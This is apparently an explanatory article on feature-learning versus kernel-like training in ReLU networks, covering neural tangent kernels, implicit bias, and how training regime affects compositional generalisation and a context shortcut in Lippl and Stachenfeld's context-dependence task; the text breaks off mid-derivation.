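# Feature-learning and kernel-like ReLU networks: how the training regime affects compositional generalisation and context shortcuts

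## What separates a network that learns features from one that acts like a kernel?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. A large network can usually match the examples with many settings of its weights, and those settings give different answers on other inputs. How a trained network generalises therefore depends on which setting training reaches.

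Theorists distinguish two training regimes for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive input unchanged. In the feature-learning, or rich, regime, the hidden units between input and output change substantially during training and come to encode the task. In the kernel-like, or lazy, regime, the weights change so little relative to their size that the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. Networks trained in the two regimes can both fit the training data perfectly and still give different outputs for new inputs.

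Compositional generalisation means answering correctly on new combinations of components that each appeared in training. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a pink elephant, which anyone who knows pink things and elephants can imagine at once. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. A network that relies on a shortcut scores well only while the correlation holds. In the paper's context-dependence task, a context cue determines which of two features matters, and the cue itself can serve as a shortcut.

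### The network, gradient descent and kernel prediction

The simplest ReLU network has one layer of hidden units. For an input vector x it computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ · x).

Hidden unit j has an input weight vector wⱼ and an output weight aⱼ. The unit is active when wⱼ · x is positive, so the direction of wⱼ determines which inputs the unit responds to, and that response is the unit's "feature".

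Gradient descent starts from random weights θ₀ and repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. (Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps.) If the error is half the squared difference between output and target, summed over training examples xᵢ with targets yᵢ, one step with learning rate η changes the weights by

Δθ = η Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) ∇f(xᵢ).

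Here ∇f(xᵢ), the gradient, lists how much the output on xᵢ changes per unit of change in each weight.

A kernel method has no hidden units to train. It starts from a fixed similarity function K(x, x′), the kernel, and predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples:

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

Training sets only the coefficients cᵢ. The output for a new input depends on the training examples it resembles, and training cannot change how that resemblance is measured.

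### How a network turns into a kernel method

To see how a network can end up in that form, follow one gradient step and ask what it does to the output on some arbitrary input x. For a small step, the change in output is the gradient at x times the change in the weights, ∇f(x) · Δθ. Putting in the expression for Δθ gives

Δf(x) ≈ η Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) K(x, xᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced this inner product of gradients as the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The argument so far holds for any network and any small step. But the gradients depend on the current weights, so the kernel generally changes during training.

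Now suppose the weights stay so close to θ₀ that the gradients hardly change. A first-order expansion around the initial weights then describes the network throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

This linearised network is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in x. Its kernel is constant, so the contributions of successive training steps add up. The final output is therefore exactly a kernel prediction, equal to the initial output plus Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where cᵢ is η times the sum of the errors on example i over training.

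For the one-hidden-layer ReLU network the kernel has an explicit form. The output changes with aⱼ at the rate of the unit's activity, and with wⱼ at the rate aⱼx while the unit is active. Hence

K(x, x′) = Σⱼ [(wⱼ · x)(wⱼ · x′) + aⱼ² (x · x′)],

where the sum runs over the units active on both inputs. So the kernel can change because weights grow, and also because units turn and become active on different inputs.

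Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the NTK of a fully connected network approaches a fixed function and stays constant during training. As width grows, each hidden unit's activity changes less during training, but the combined effect of these changes on the output stays large. Their proof that the NTK stays constant assumes a twice-differentiable activation function, which excludes ReLU because it has a corner at zero, though they expected the assumption to be unnecessary.

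### An example with two weights

The smallest case that shows both regimes is f = uv, where the weights u and v start equal and the target is one unit above the initial output. The gradient is (v, u), so the kernel is u² + v².

When the weights start at u = v = 10, raising the output from 100 to 101 takes each weight to about 10.05, an increase of 0.5%. The kernel grows by 1%, from 200 to 202, so a linear approximation with a fixed kernel is nearly exact.

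If the weights instead start at u = v = 0.01, the output must go from 0.0001 to 1.0001, and each weight ends just above 1. The weights grow about 100-fold and the kernel about 10,000-fold. No approximation around the starting point could stay accurate over that range, even though the output has to change by the same amount as before.

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) gives a general criterion of this kind. It uses the ratio of two quantities. The first is the initial distance from the target times the size of the second derivative of the output with respect to the weights, and the second is the square of the size of the first derivative. A ratio far below one is sufficient, but not necessary, for training to be kernel-like. For the two weights, the second derivative has size 1, so the ratio is 1/200 from the large start and 5,000 from the small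 one.

### What sets the regime

The scale of the initial weights is the most direct control over which regime a network trains in. In a one-hidden-layer ReLU network without separate bias terms, doubling every weight quadruples the output, so starting with larger weights has the same effect as multiplying the output by a constant, provided the initial output stays near the range of the targets. Experimenters can arrange this by making hidden units cancel in pairs. Chizat and colleagues proved that if the output is multiplied by α and starts at zero, the weights travel a distance proportional to 1/α over a given training time. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) reproduce the effect in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* with a 200-unit network trained to imitate a network of three hidden units. The weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target units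 when α was 0.1, but when α was 30 they barely moved, even though the error fell.

Wide networks act like kernels only under particular scaling choices, which was the main point of Chizat and colleagues. Suppose a network's output is the sum of m hidden units divided by √m. If every unit's contribution shifts by about 1/√m in the same direction, the output changes by about 1, so no single unit has to change much. If the sum is divided by m instead, the same output change requires each unit to change by an amount that does not shrink with width. As Simon and colleagues recount, the standard parameterisation, in which initial weights shrink as one over the square root of width, leads to the kernel-like limit as width goes to infinity. The extra downscaling from dividing the output by m leads to a feature-learning limit. The maximal-update parameterisation extends this idea to networks of any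 depth, with matching rules for how initial weights and learning rates scale with width.

The remaining control is the balance between layers. In the two-weight example, u² and v² grow at the same rate under gradient flow, so their difference never changes. If u starts at 10 and v at 0, the output starts at zero. Raising it to 1 takes v only to about 0.1, and the kernel goes from 100 to 100.02. The network is kernel-like because nearly all the change is in v, while the kernel depends mostly on u, which is large and barely changes.

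Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, worked out what this conservation law implies for larger networks. With equal learning rates, the conserved quantity for each hidden unit is δ = a² − ‖w‖², the squared output weight minus the squared length of the input vector. In wide linear networks, strong imbalance of the same sign across the units produces kernel-like training, whichever layer is larger. ReLU networks behave differently, because the direction of w decides when the unit is active:

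- If the input vectors are large and the output weights small (a "downstream" start), the input vectors hardly turn. Training reweights a fixed set of features, and the kernel stays put unless there are too few units to fit the data that way.
- If the input vectors are small and the output weights large (an "upstream" start), a short movement is enough to swing an input vector round. At small overall scale the units quickly become active on different inputs, and the kernel changes fast.

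In their experiments with 100-dimensional inputs, the upstream start at small overall scale gave the lowest test error, but training was still kernel-like when the overall scale was large enough. The rule that small weights give feature learning therefore works fairly well for balanced layers but can fail for unbalanced ones.

The total distance the weights travel can be a misleading gauge of the regime, because in the upstream case they travel a short way while the features change completely. Kunin and colleagues therefore compare the kernel on the training examples before and after training. They treat each kernel matrix as a long vector and take one minus the cosine of the angle between the two. A value near zero indicates kernel-like training, and a value well above zero indicates feature learning. The measure ignores changes in the kernel's overall size, so it would give exactly zero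 for the two-weight network, whose kernel on a single input is one number. Other researchers count how many hidden units switch between active and inactive on the training inputs, or compare hidden activity directly. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists agree that feature learning requires at least a change in the hidden activity on a given input.

### What each regime minimises

When many functions fit the data, the two regimes tend towards different ones. The kernel-like case is easier to derive. In the linearised network, every gradient step adds multiples of the gradients at the training examples, so the total weight change is a combination of those gradients. Any other weight change that gives the same training outputs differs from it by a vector at right angles to all of them, which only adds length. With squared error, gradient descent therefore ends at the shortest weight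 change that fits the data. This means kernel-like training selects the function with the smallest kernel norm among those that fit, where a function's kernel norm is the length of the shortest weight change that produces it.

Classifiers are usually trained with the logistic loss, which approaches zero without reaching it, so the weights keep growing and only their direction settles. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of a linear classifier's weights converges to that of the hard-margin support vector machine solution. This solution is the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a margin (the correct label, plus or minus one, times the output) of at least 1. Convergence is very slow. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) restates the result for a linear model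 on arbitrary fixed features, which is the form needed for the kernel-like regime.

In the feature-learning regime the corresponding quantity is the weight cost, Σⱼ |aⱼ| ‖wⱼ‖, which multiplies each hidden unit's absolute output weight by the length of its input weight vector and sums over units. It comes from the ordinary sum of squared weights. Dividing a unit's output weight by a positive number and multiplying its input weight vector by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Among these rescalings, half the sum of the unit's squared weights is smallest when |a| = ‖w‖, where it equals |a| ‖w‖. In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) use this equivalence, which goes back to earlier work, to study what small weights imply about the function.

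The weight penalty adds up sizes, whereas the kernel norm adds up squares, so the weight penalty favours few, shared units. For example, suppose a network has three hidden units with input vectors of length one, and only the output weights can change. A shared unit responds with 1 to both training examples, A and B, and two private units respond with 1 to A alone and B alone, respectively. The network must output 1 for both examples, so if the shared unit has output weight s, each private unit must have output weight 1 − s. The weight penalty is s + 2(1 − s) for s between 0 and 1, which is lowest at s = 1, where the private units have zero weight. The sum of squares, s² + 2(1 − s)², is lowest at s = 2/3, which gives each private unit a weight of 1/3. On a new input that activates only the shared unit, the first solution outputs 1 and the second outputs 2/3.

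### Where the theorems hold

Later arguments rely on the claim that feature-learning networks minimise the weight cost, but this has been proved only under certain conditions.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that any direction in which a network's weights settle satisfies the first-order conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions) for minimising the sum of squared weights with all margins at least 1. The network must be homogeneous, meaning that scaling all the weights by a factor scales the output by a fixed power of that factor, as in ReLU networks without bias terms. The loss must have an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does, and training must already have classified every training example correctly. For ReLU networks, the proof covers gradient flow, not finite steps. Meeting the KKT conditions guarantees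 the true minimum for a linear model but not for a ReLU network, which can reach a point that no small adjustment would improve to first order even though a solution with a much smaller sum of squared weights exists elsewhere.

In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) take infinitely many hidden units whose initial directions cover every possibility, and they assume that training converges in direction, which nobody had proved. Under these conditions, training both layers yields the global optimum, which is the largest margin for a given overall weight size (their norm matches this size up to a constant factor). Training only the output layer yields a kernel support vector machine. The full theorem needs a smoother activation such as the squared ReLU; for ReLU itself they have a partial version whose main assumption they call "arguably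 too strong". They give no bound on how long convergence takes.

Neither theorem requires small initial weights. Chizat and Bach trained a ReLU network from very large initial weights, and the classifier first approached the maximum-margin solution for the tangent kernel, then left it and ended at the solution with low weight norm. With the logistic loss, the kernel-like regime can therefore be a stage of training, and the solution an experimenter sees depends on when training stops. Once the network fits the data, its weights grow more slowly than the logarithm of training time, so an ordinary training run may well stop in the first stage.

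Savarese and colleagues prove results about the solutions with the smallest weight norm, without claiming that gradient descent finds them. With N training points, at least one of these solutions needs at most N + 1 hidden units, however many are available. For a single input variable, with biases excluded from the norm, joining the training points with straight lines is optimal. Other curves are often equally good. Networks with 20 and 100 hidden units, trained on the same ten points, reached the same minimal norm with visibly different curves. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and Srebro, 2019) extends the characterisation to several inputs.

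Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, show that actual training can leave few distinct units in regression. They study very wide one-hidden-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (which uses randomly drawn examples at each step) with added noise and weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. In the limit of vanishing noise, the hidden units' input weights and biases line up along at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a flat cut can split the training inputs into two groups. No two of these directions give the same pattern of positive, negative and zero responses on the training inputs. In an example with 1,000 hidden units and two input dimensions, the weights collapse onto a few directions.

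Earlier proofs of such a collapse mostly needed special data, such as mutually orthogonal inputs, and often a small or balanced initialisation. This one allows arbitrary distinct inputs, but it assumes that certain limits exist, and its bound is only sometimes informative. The bound allows up to 91 directions for ten points in general position in a plane, whatever the network's width, and more than 30 trillion for 100 points in ten dimensions. The evidence that training tends to produce few distinct units in practice comes more from experiments than from this bound.

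### One name for several kinds of learning

Kernel-like training is a fairly precise notion, since a fixed kernel and fixed training data determine the network's behaviour, but feature learning is much less precise. Kunin and colleagues note that researchers commonly define the rich regime as whatever is not lazy. Their upstream and balanced initialisations both count as rich, though the weights move quite differently under each.

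Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) use this to argue against the dichotomy itself in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*. Networks with different architectures, learning rules or data can all change their features but end up with different ones, and some changes do harm, as when a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The authors propose measuring "manifold capacity", which is based on the cloud of hidden activity that each class of inputs produces and on how few dimensions a random projection can keep while a linear boundary still separates the clouds. In experiments with a scale factor that moved networks from lazy to rich, this measure tracked the degree of feature learning better than conventional measures did. The shape of the clouds also showed distinct stages within a single training run and different strategies in networks of different richness.

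The objection seems right, and it limits what the label can explain. If a network is in the feature-learning regime, we know that its kernel changed, but not that it reached the solution with the lowest weight cost or that its new features are the ones the task needs.

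## What is the context-dependence task, and where is its shortcut?

To find out which solution a trained network has reached, an experimenter needs inputs on which the candidate solutions give different answers. Lippl and Stachenfeld's context-dependence task includes such inputs and is small enough to work through by counting.

### The task and its three versions

Each of the 72 inputs (2 × 6 × 6) combines a context cue with two possible values and two features with six possible values each. Three values of each feature belong to category 1 and three to category 2. Under the context rule, the correct answer is the category of feature 1 in context 1 and the category of feature 2 in context 2. Lippl and Stachenfeld also ran an image variant, in which the cue is a shape and the features are its horizontal and vertical positions. For example, the network might have to categorise a heart by its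 horizontal position and a square by its vertical position.

The simplest way to code an input is as a list of 14 zeros and ones, with one entry for each context and each feature value, and a one for each of the three values present. Two values of a feature are equally similar whether or not they share a category, so the network can learn the categories only from the labels. The context cue is coded the same way as the features, with two values instead of six, and nothing else marks it as a context.

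The held-out inputs all come from one block, in which feature 1 indicates category 2 and feature 2 indicates category 1. The block has 3 × 3 = 9 feature pairs, each shown in both contexts, for a total of 18 inputs. CD-3 holds out the whole block, CD-2 holds out the pairs formed from two of the three values of each feature, and CD-1 holds out a single pair.

| Version | Feature pairs held out | Held-out inputs | Training inputs | Training inputs that context alone predicts |
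|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-1 | 1 | 2 | 70 | 36 (18/35, or 51%) |
| CD-2 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 36 (9/16, or 56%) |
| CD-3 | 9 | 18 | 54 | 36 (2/3, or 67%) |

(The names can mislead. Features in the image variant have only four values, so holding out four pairs removes the whole block, and the version called CD-2 there corresponds to CD-3 here.)

Even in CD-3, every feature value occurs in both contexts during training, and only the pairing of the two features is new in the held-out inputs. A network that has learned the context rule will therefore get every held-out input right.

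### How the context cue comes to predict the answer

Over all 72 inputs, the context cue alone doesn't help predict the answer, because half the answers in each context are category 1. Holding out the block upsets this balance. Every input in the block has the answer category 2 in context 1, where feature 1 determines the answer, and category 1 in context 2, where feature 2 does. This leaves context 1 with 18 training inputs whose answer is category 1 and 9 whose answer is category 2, and context 2 with the reverse. Guessing category 1 in context 1 and category 2 in context 2 is therefore right on 36 of the 54 training inputs.

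By itself, that rule does poorly, making 18 errors on the 54 training examples, compared with 9 for either feature alone. Problems arise when a network combines the context cue with the features.

### The majority vote

The following argument goes beyond Lippl and Stachenfeld's account but relies only on the task's definition. Context 1 counts as one vote for category 1, and context 2 as one vote for category 2. Each feature counts as one vote for the category its value belongs to. Each row below covers 18 inputs, nine in each context.

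| Category of feature 1 | Category of feature 2 | Context 1: correct answer / vote | Context 2: correct answer / vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 |

When the two features agree, they outvote the context, and the majority vote gives the same answer as the context rule. When they disagree, the context breaks the tie. The result matches the context rule if feature 1 indicates category 1 and feature 2 indicates category 2, but is the opposite if the features are reversed. CD-3 holds out exactly these reversed inputs, so the majority vote is right on all 54 training inputs and wrong on all 18 held-out ones.

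The CD-2 training data includes five of the block's nine pairs, and the CD-1 training data includes eight. The vote therefore gives the wrong answer on 10 of the 64 training inputs in CD-2 and 16 of the 70 in CD-1, and these inputs are the counterexamples to the shortcut.

A vote with unequal weights cannot classify both the training pairs and the pairs from the block correctly, even if every context and feature value has its own weight. Take a training pair in which feature 1 indicates category 1 and feature 2 indicates category 2. Switching from context 1 to context 2 changes the correct answer from category 1 to category 2, so context 1's weight must favour category 1 more than context 2's does. For a pair from the block, the same switch changes the answer from category 2 to category 1, so context 1's weight must favour category 1 less. No set of weights can do both, so a single pair from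 the block, shown in both contexts, is enough to rule out every weighted vote.

The counterexamples still don't force a network to adopt the context rule. It could keep the vote and memorise the exceptions, 10 of them in CD-2 and 16 in CD-1. They make the shortcut more costly, and whether the cost is high enough depends on the learner. (For feature-learning ReLU networks it evidently is, since they generalise on CD-1 and CD-2 and fail only on CD-3.)

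Lippl and Stachenfeld attribute the difference between versions to how well context predicts the training answers. It does so two-thirds of the time in CD-3 and 9/16 of the time in CD-2. According to the voting argument, the difference depends instead on whether any training input contradicts the vote. Both factors change together across the three versions, so comparing the versions cannot show which one explains the difference.

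Some evidence from a simpler problem suggests that contradiction matters separately. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, trained classifiers on inputs with one feature that determines the label and one distractor, and tested them on a combination missing from training. Accuracy on that combination was much higher with other training sets that had the same correlation between distractor and label, 0.58, but a different mix of combinations. At that correlation, every alternative mix must include some examples of the previously missing combination. A direct test on the context-dependence task would keep a few inputs from the block but show them rarely, so that context stays almost as predictive as in CD-3.

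How the experimenter chooses the held-out inputs matters a great deal. If Lippl and Stachenfeld had held out nine of the 36 feature pairs at random, about seven of the block's nine pairs would have stayed in training on average. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) make the wider point in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, using networks trained to apply sequences of simple functions. Accuracy on new sequences fell steadily as the positions and neighbours of each function in the test set diverged from those in training. They attribute inconsistent findings about compositional generalisation largely to researchers' ad hoc choice of splits.

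### What the CD-3 training data leave open

Since the vote and the context rule agree on all 54 training inputs of CD-3, no measure of training accuracy can favour one over the other. It helps to list everything that fits. Suppose a rule depends only on the context and on the category of each feature. The training data then fix its answer everywhere except in the block, where it needs one answer for context 1 and one for context 2. That leaves four rules:

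- The context rule gets all the held-out inputs right.
- The majority vote gets all of them wrong.
- A rule that always answers category 1 in the block gets half of them right.
- A rule that always answers category 2 in the block also gets half right.

The last two rules are also weighted votes. For example, if feature 2 gets two votes and ties go to category 1, the result is the rule that assigns category 1 to everything in the block. The context rule is the only one of the four that a weighted vote cannot reproduce.

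The data alone cannot determine which of these rules a network learns. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that this is true of all learning from examples. He used "bias" to mean any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, other than consistency with the training examples, as *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) lists the sources of a neural network's biases as its architecture, any symmetry built into it, the optimiser, the scale of the initial weights and the point at which training stops. The initial scale also helps determine the training regime, so the regime could affect which rule a network learns in CD-3.

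Even a single architecture can generalise either by rule or by similarity. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) tested transformers on a similar ambiguity with two features. The transformers followed a rule based on one feature when the examples were stored in their weights during training, but relied on overall similarity to the examples when these were part of the input.

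*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two reasons a network can learn a shortcut. In a structural failure, a network that ignored the shortcut would score worse on the training data. For example, a skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carry information that may be absent from the rest of the image. In an underspecified problem, such as CD-3, a network could learn the intended solution without losing accuracy, but other solutions fit the training data equally well.

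D'Amour and colleagues detect underspecification by training the same model from several random starting points and looking for different behaviour on specially designed tests. This works when the learner has no strong bias towards one solution. But *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) found that when several cues predicted the training labels equally well, networks relied on them in a consistent order of preference across architectures and initialisations. Networks trained on CD-3 could therefore all take the same shortcut even if the data didn't favour it.

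### Is the vote a mistake?

The vote is a reasonable inference from the 54 examples alone, since it fits them all and nothing in them shows that the experimenter regards one component as a context. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, acknowledge the same about their own toy example. They trained a network to tell stars from moons on images where each shape appeared only in certain corners, and it learned to classify by location. They write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and the network could not have inferred it from the training data.

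One might hope that simplicity would favour the context rule, but it depends on what the network has to produce. Write c for the context, s₁ for feature 1 and s₂ for feature 2, each +1 if it stands for category 1 and −1 if it stands for category 2. The context rule is then

y = ½(s₁ + s₂) + ½c(s₁ − s₂),

which needs products of the context with each feature. The vote needs only the sign of c + s₁ + s₂, with no products at all, so it looks simpler to a classifier that only has to get the sign right. If the output must be exactly +1 or −1, the plain sum no longer works, because it can also be 3 or −3. The formula for an exact majority is

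y = ½(c + s₁ + s₂ − c s₁ s₂),

and its product of all three components is more complicated than anything in the context rule.

Human judgement is not a clear guide here either. In Dasgupta and colleagues' two-feature "partial exposure" problem, a learner sees a green diamond called "dax", and a purple diamond and a purple circle both called "fep". People typically go by colour and call a green circle "dax". Those examples, however, show directly that shape alone does not determine the label, whereas nothing in CD-3 contradicts the vote. Dasgupta and colleagues also argue that the better way to extrapolate depends on the application. Applying one rule everywhere helps with unseen combinations, but it can overgeneralise where rare cases are true exceptions.

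The vote is better described as a failure to do what the experimenter wanted than as a failure of inference, though it can still matter a lot in practice. The same problem arises with goals in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that when a proxy goal earns high reward throughout training, inductive biases largely determine whether the system learns the proxy or the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses this by selecting training situations in which pursuing the proxy does badly. The extra inputs in CD-1 and CD-2 likewise make the context shortcut do badly during training.

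### Why accuracy below chance points to the shortcut

With two categories, random guessing gets about 50% of the held-out inputs right. A network that ignores the context gets exactly 50%, because it gives the same answer for a held-out pair in both contexts, and the correct answers are opposite. To score below 50% over the whole held-out set, a network has to use the context, and do so in the wrong direction more often than in the right one.

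The majority vote scores zero, and so would a network that relied on context alone and memorised the 18 training exceptions. A very low score therefore shows that the network uses the context as evidence for a category, but not exactly how it combines that evidence with the features. A score near 50% is harder to interpret, especially as an average over several networks, because half of them might follow the context rule and half the vote.

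A shortcut can reduce accuracy to chance or below it, depending on the test data. In the stars and moons example, accuracy fell to chance because position no longer predicted shape in the test images. In the held-out block, the link between context and answer is reversed, so a network that relies on that link is systematically wrong. Dasgupta and colleagues use such a reversal to measure how much more a network relies on one feature than another. They trained a network on film reviews in which the presence of the word "film" matched the sentiment perfectly, then tested it on reviews in which the two conflicted. It classified 19.7% of these correctly, so its answers matched the word rather than the sentiment about four times in five.

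## What can a kernel-like network generalise to, and when does it take the context shortcut?

A kernel-like network predicts from a fixed similarity between inputs, called its kernel. In the context-dependence task, two inputs share none, one, two or all three of their components (the context cue and the two features), and in the 14-entry coding their inner product equals the number they share. Because all inputs have the same length, the NTK of a wide network that starts from random weights depends on the two inputs only through this inner product, so it takes just four values. Lippl and Stachenfeld call such kernels "compositionally structured" and worked out what a model with one can generalise to.

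### Adding up familiar conjunctions

A conjunction is a combination of component values, such as "context 1 with feature value 3". A single value also counts as a conjunction. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that, with a compositionally structured kernel, the output for any input is a sum of terms, one for each of the input's conjunctions that also occurs in at least one training example. They call such a function conjunction-wise additive.

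The proof regroups the kernel prediction f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ). Write κₖ for the similarity of two inputs that share k components, and split each similarity into the part that each shared conjunction contributes:

- δ₀ = κ₀ is the baseline similarity of inputs that share nothing.
- δ₁ = κ₁ − δ₀ is what one shared component adds.
- δ₂ = κ₂ − 2δ₁ − δ₀ is what a shared pair adds beyond its two components.
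- δ₃ = κ₃ − 3δ₂ − 3δ₁ − δ₀ is what the full triple adds beyond everything smaller.

K(x, xᵢ) is then the baseline plus one δ for every conjunction that x and xᵢ share. If we group the terms by conjunction instead of by training example, each conjunction J in x contributes δ_J times the sum of the coefficients cᵢ over the training examples containing J. That product depends only on the values in J, so it is the value the theorem assigns to J. If no training example contains J, the sum is empty and J contributes nothing.

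The model can still fit its training data. Each training example has its own full conjunction, so the model can give it any output as long as δ₃ is positive. But a new input's full conjunction never occurred in training, so the model can only use the smaller conjunctions.

The theorem is exact only when all values of a component are equally similar to one another. To test other cases, Lippl and Stachenfeld gave every conjunction a random 100-dimensional vector, which makes some conjunctions similar by chance. Individual models could then be far from additive, but the average over 100 models was additive, as they had proved it should be. Chance similarities therefore produce noise but no new kind of systematic generalisation.

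### Rules that fit the form and rules that don't

In a held-out input of the context-dependence task, only the pairing of the two features is new, along with the full conjunction that contains it. The output is therefore

f = f(context) + f(feature 1) + f(feature 2) + f(context, feature 1) + f(context, feature 2).

The context rule fits this form. In context 1, each conjunction of the context with a value of feature 1 contributes +1 or −1, depending on the value's category. In context 2, the conjunctions with values of feature 2 do the same. All other contributions are zero. A kernel-like network can therefore generalise correctly, in principle.

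A kernel-like network cannot solve transitive equivalence. In this task, a learner judges whether two items belong to the same class, and must infer from A = B and B = C that A = C. Because each input has only two components, the network's output for a new pair is f₁(first item) + f₂(second item). Suppose A and C belong to one class, D and F belong to another, and the pairs (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C) are all new. The outputs should be positive for the first two pairs and negative for the last two. But the first two outputs have the same sum as the last two, f₁(A) + f₁(D) + f₂(C) + f₂(F), and this sum cannot be both positive and negative. Feature-learning networks can solve the task because they can build hidden units that respond similarly to equivalent items.

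A kernel model also fails on a slightly changed version of the context-dependence task. Suppose two cues signal context 1, two others signal context 2, and training never pairs certain feature values with one cue of each kind. A person might notice that two cues mean the same thing and apply the same rule to the unseen combinations. A kernel model has not been trained on the conjunctions of those cues and values, so switching between the two cues shifts its output by the same amount whichever of those values the features take, but the correct output rises for some feature pairs and falls for others.

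Kernel models generalise on transitive ordering, even though it looks much like transitive equivalence. Given A > B and B > C, a model can infer A > C by giving each item a rank and outputting the difference between ranks, which is a sum of one value per item. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, added one exception to such an order, so that a lower item beats a higher one and the items between them form a loop. Their kernel models still ranked the items and used the full conjunctions to memorise the exception. The models ordered items correctly within the stretch above the loop and within the stretch below it, but some kernels made systematic errors when comparing items across the two stretches. Kernel models never make such errors on an order without exceptions. Fine-tuned language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters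 were similarly unreliable on comparisons across the stretches. So even when a sum could express the right rule, a model may learn a different sum, depending on its kernel.

### Salience

To compare kernels, Lippl and Stachenfeld take δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ from the proof, drop the baseline, and rescale so that the contributions of all the conjunctions in an input add to one. The result is the salience S(k;C), which measures how strongly the representation encodes each conjunction of k out of C components. An input with three components has three single values, three pairs and one triple, so 3S(1;3) + 3S(2;3) + S(3;3) = 1.

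The more salient a conjunction is, the smaller the weights needed to use it. A kernel with these saliences is equivalent to having one separate feature per conjunction, scaled by the square root of its salience. As Cheng and Lippl show for two components, the squared weight norm is then the sum, over all conjunctions, of the squared contribution divided by the salience. A kernel model learns the function with the smallest weight norm that fits the training data, so it relies most on conjunctions that are salient and that many training examples share.

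The saliences follow from known formulas. Cho and Saul (2011), in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, give the kernel of a wide layer of random units as a function of the angle between inputs. If u is the cosine of that angle, the ReLU version is

κ₁(u) = [u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)] / π.

This kernel results from training only the output weights. When both layers train, the NTK adds the term u(π − arccos u)/π (Bietti and Mairal, 2019, *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*). Inputs that share k of three components have u = k/3, so the ReLU similarities for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.3183, 0.5028, 0.7254 and 1. A single component adds 0.5028 − 0.3183 = 0.1845, a pair adds 0.0381 and the triple adds 0.0139. Dividing each by their combined total of 0.6817 gives the second row below. The other rows use the same procedure, applying the formula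 once per layer. All rows assume unit-length inputs and no bias terms.

| Kernel | S(1;3) | S(2;3) | S(3;3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input itself | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU, 1 random layer | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| ReLU, 2 random layers | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| ReLU, 3 random layers | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| ReLU, 1 hidden layer, NTK | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Squared ReLU, 1 random layer | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
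| Squared ReLU, 2 random layers | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The input encodes only single components, and each layer mixes them further. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that the salience of pairs rises and then falls with depth, while the salience of the triple keeps rising. Salience also depends on the nonlinearity, and the squared ReLU makes pairs unusually salient.

For ReLU networks, they also derived that as the number of random layers grows, the salience of the full conjunction tends to one and every other salience tends to zero, although one inequality in the proof rests on inspecting a plot. Each ReLU layer makes all inputs more alike, but the extra similarity between partly overlapping inputs shrinks faster than the gap between identical and different ones. In the limit, a kernel model on top of the network can only memorise, because no training example is more informative about a new input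 than any other. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) splits kernels in a similar way and treats pure memorisation and pure factorisation as two theoretical limits, with real networks probably somewhere in between.

### The memorisation leak

Symbolic addition is the simplest task on which salience distorts the answers. Each of two components stands for a hidden number, such as −4 to 4, and the target is their sum. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained kernel models on all pairs in which at least one component came from a small set of p values, and tested them on the remaining pairs. The task is additive, so a perfect solution exists. The models nevertheless gave answers that were too small by a constant factor,

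m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S), where S = S(1;2).

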